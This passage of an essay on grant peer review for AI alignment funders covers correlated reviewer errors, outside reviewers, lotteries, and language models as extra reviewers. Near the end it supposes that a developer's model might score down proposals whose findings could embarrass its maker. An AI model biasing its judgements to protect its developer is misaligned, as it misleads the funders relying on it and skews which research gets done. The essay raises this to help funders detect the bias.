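At the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, colleagues score an application after the lead manager does. Scoring independently would require them to read more, and few people in the field have time for that. As a compromise, colleagues could score the application's summary first, then read the lead's assessment and score again.

Discussion can also correct mistakes, so funders shouldn't necessarily abandon it. Wang cites a study in which discussion moved roughly one application in ten across a hypothetical funding line, more often from above it to below, but nobody knows whether those changes improved the selection. A funder that kept the scores from before and after discussion could eventually compare both with the projects' results. Independent scoring would not remove errors that come from reviewers' shared training.

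### Reviewers from outside the network

Replacing a panel member with an outsider can reduce those errors even if the outsider is a less accurate judge. Suppose the three members of a panel have a quarter of their error variance in common, as in the model. If the funder replaces one of them with an equally accurate reviewer who doesn't share that error, the correlation between the panel's average score and quality rises from 0.58 to 0.63. The swap helps until the outsider's error variance reaches 8, twice an insider's. At that point, the outsider's scores correlate with quality at only 0.33, compared with 0.45 for an insider's.

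An outsider with no knowledge of the subject would still make the panel worse. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, only specialists' scores predicted results, and Li found that NIH reviewers judged quality better in their own area. The best candidates are therefore people with the relevant technical skill but no ties to the applicants, such as a learning theorist or a computer security researcher. The range of fields among the Alignment Project's winners suggests that such people exist.

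Outsiders might also reject the premise of the research. A statistician who thinks advanced AI poses no special danger may mark down every alignment proposal, however sound its method. A funder could ask outsiders to score only whether the plan would work, and have insiders judge whether the answer would matter. It should also give each proposal the same mix of insiders and outsiders, because specialists tend to score more harshly.

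The direct costs are fees and briefing time. Insiders would probably write the briefing, though, and could pass on their own mistakes in it.

### A second panel for a sample of proposals

Having a second panel review the same proposals shows how much decisions depend on who makes them, but in a small field the result can mislead. In the model, the mean scores of two three-person panels correlate at 0.43 if all errors are independent. If both panels come from the same network and share a quarter of their error variance, the correlation rises to 0.67, and the funder might conclude that its process is unusually reliable. If the second panel comes from a different network with shared errors of its own, the correlation is 0.33.

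A funder could use that contrast to look for shared error by sending the same proposals to two extra panels, one from inside the network and one from outside, and checking which agreed more with the original panel. Detecting a difference as large as 0.67 against 0.33 would take about 60 proposals. With three reviewers on each extra panel, that means 360 extra reviews, more than the 303 needed for three people to review all 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist. Several funders might have to share the cost.

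Even then, the outside panel might agree less because its members know less about the subject. The funder would need research results to tell whether the insiders shared errors or had better judgement.

A smaller trial could detect only severe problems. With 30 proposals and an observed correlation of 0.43, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. A funder might prefer to choose the 30 from proposals near the funding line, where a second panel's opinion could change the decision. That is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but those proposals would be similar in quality, so the two panels would agree less than on a random sample.

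### A draw among near-equal proposals

A lottery limited to proposals near the funding cutoff has little downside and prevents a reviewer's friendship with an applicant from deciding who gets the last grant. But it can't help a kind of research that the whole panel has screened out.

A funder first has to decide which proposals count as nearly equal. Goldberg and colleagues suggest scoring each proposal under several reasonable weightings of the criteria and recording the range of totals. This suits alignment, where reviewers may disagree about how far a project's importance can make up for a low chance of success. Suppose one proposal scores 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility, and another scores 6 and 7. If importance counts for between 30% and 70% of the total, and feasibility for the rest, the first proposal ranges from 5.5 to 7.5 and the second from 6.3 to 6.7. Because the ranges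 overlap, the funder could draw lots between them.

An alignment funder that chose grants by lottery would learn little from treating the lottery as an experiment, because it would involve far fewer than the roughly 800 researchers that a study like New Zealand's would need.

The strongest objection to a lottery in this field is that funders sometimes run out of staff time before they run out of money. Coefficient Giving has rejected or delayed plausible proposals because nobody had time to evaluate them, and a lottery held after review would not help with that. A lottery for review slots would at least give every applicant the same chance of being reviewed, but staff would still have to check each selected proposal for potential harm.

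### Following up rejected applicants

The Alignment Project made 60 grants in its first round. Even if it had an agreed measure of success, 60 grants would be too few to show whether its panel is about as skilled as NIH's panels.

The number of projects needed to detect a correlation *r* is approximately

*n* = (2.80 / artanh *r*)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which statisticians use to give correlations a nearly bell-shaped error. The 2.80 corresponds to an 80% chance of finding a real correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

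| Projects with known results | Smallest correlation reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 60 (all funded) | 0.35 |
| 101 (all shortlisted) | 0.28 |
| 194 | 0.20 |
| 800 (all applications) | 0.10 |

If the true correlation among the 60 grants were 0.2, a study would find a significant result only about a third of the time. If scores correlated with results at 0.2 across the shortlist and the project had funded the top 60 by score, range restriction would reduce the correlation among those 60 to about 0.13. A study would need around 450 grants to detect a correlation that small.

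Following up on rejected applicants therefore enlarges the sample and restores the full range of scores. Wang traced 85.9% of the rejected conference papers from 2022 or earlier, which had had more time than newer ones to appear in citation databases. Rejected proposals would be harder to trace, but a funder could ask applicants for permission to send them a short survey a year or two later.

Surveying rejected applicants would mostly take staff time. If 39% of the Alignment Project's roughly 740 rejected applicants replied, the same share as in New Zealand's survey, there would be about 290 replies, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.16. People whose projects went well might be more likely to reply, which would bias the result.

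The funder could keep the effect of its grant money out of the comparison by looking only at rejected applicants and checking whether those with better scores did better work. Some of them will have found money elsewhere, perhaps because other funders liked the same proposals, so the funder should also record who did. If the funder did not score each proposal, it would have to start doing so in the next round.

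Funders would still have to decide what counts as a good result. They could start with modest measures, such as whether the project answered its question or whether another group used its method, and ask people who haven't seen the panel's scores to judge.

### Language models as extra reviewers

Some funders already use AI to screen applications. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, where an algorithm flags immature proposals and a person decides whether to remove them. CRANE, a British cybersecurity funder, used AI to reject half the applications before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE agreed to look at all of them again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*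 (2026).

A language model could also serve as an additional reviewer, since it is cheap and has no personal ties to the applicants. Most studies of this idea measure how well models match human reviewers rather than how well they predict research results.

In the British data, the best of six models had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores. Individual reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.24 with one another, so the model was slightly worse than a human reviewer at predicting another reviewer's score. Given two proposals, it picked the one reviewers preferred 57–61% of the time. It saw only part of each application, and the funder's security rules limited the study to small and medium-sized models, so today's best models might do better.

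But a model that matched reviewers perfectly would also reproduce their errors. If panel scores correlate with results at 0.2 and a model's scores correlate with panel scores at 0.26, the correlation between the model's scores and results could be almost anything. Tests of whether models can predict what researchers will work on next have the same problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026), one such benchmark, warns that closely matching a community's choices doesn't by itself imply better research.

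#### Predicting results

Studies that compare models' predictions with real results are more useful to a funder. In Wen and colleagues' 2025 test, ordinary models did no better than chance, but one trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas chose correctly for 64.4% of the pairs that the human experts had judged.

Newer models do better, even without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' performance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in outcomes. Bansal and colleagues estimate that choosing the idea it ranked highest would capture about 70% of the gain from choosing the best one.

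This task was easier than judging grants. The models saw the existing code, its current score and the exact change, whereas a proposal for two years of alignment theory has no code to inspect and may never produce a score. The researchers had also asked for half the ideas to make performance worse, so the ideas probably differed more in quality than the proposals on a grant shortlist do.

*TasteVal* has similar limits. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts eight research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human attempt in less than half the computing time (2.3 times the efficiency, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the models could learn from each experiment before planning the next, whereas a grant reviewer has to decide before the work starts. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves,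 so they did not test whether models can tell which problems are worth solving, which is much of what an alignment panel has to judge.

Each task also had a clear measure of success, which many alignment projects lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid this measure on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this is not a clear disadvantage for the models.

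In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that models predicted experimental outcomes correctly 14–26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were better at judging when they were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% for outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% for those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. Newer models may have improved on this, but for now the result is a reason to ask human reviewers how confident they are and to be wary of a model's stated confidence.

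#### Models that share errors

In the shared-error model, adding a fourth insider to a panel of three raises the panel's correlation with quality from 0.58 to 0.60. Adding a language model instead would raise it to 0.65 if the model were as accurate as an insider and its errors were independent of theirs. Nobody has shown that a language model meets either condition for alignment proposals.

Adding several models to a panel would help less than adding the same number of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two AI responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

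Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but may not improve the verdict much. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones judging AI responses, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. Judging grants is a different task, though there are signs of a similar pattern. Sandström and Thelwall found that models' scores on Swedish fellowship applications correlated at 0.34 with one another and only 0.22 with the experts' scores. The models may share errors that the experts don't make, or may all respond to something real that the experts missed.

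Human reviewers could also adopt a model's errors. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* predicts that reviewers will use the same AI tools as applicants. If three reviewers each ask the same model for an opinion, the funder may receive the model's judgement three times instead of three independent judgements.

Alignment funders also face an unusual conflict of interest, because the companies that make the strongest models fund some of the research and are often its subject. A company's model might score proposals too low when the work could embarrass the company, even if nobody intended this. Funders could check for this bias by comparing the model's scores with those from another developer's model.

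A cautious funder could start with one AI model, hide its scores until the human reviewers have submitted theirs, and ask another person to read the proposals on which the model and the reviewers disagree most. This could expose mistakes the reviewers share without letting the model reject anyone. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), the Innovation and Research Caucus's review for the national funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), is stricter. It accepts AI for administrative steps such as pre-screening but advises against using it for peer review or final decisions.

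UKRI plans to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions its panels made. This will show how closely the AI agrees with the panels. To test whether the AI predicts results, UKRI would also have to follow the projects, and use only those that finished after the model's training data end, because the training data might include the results of earlier ones.
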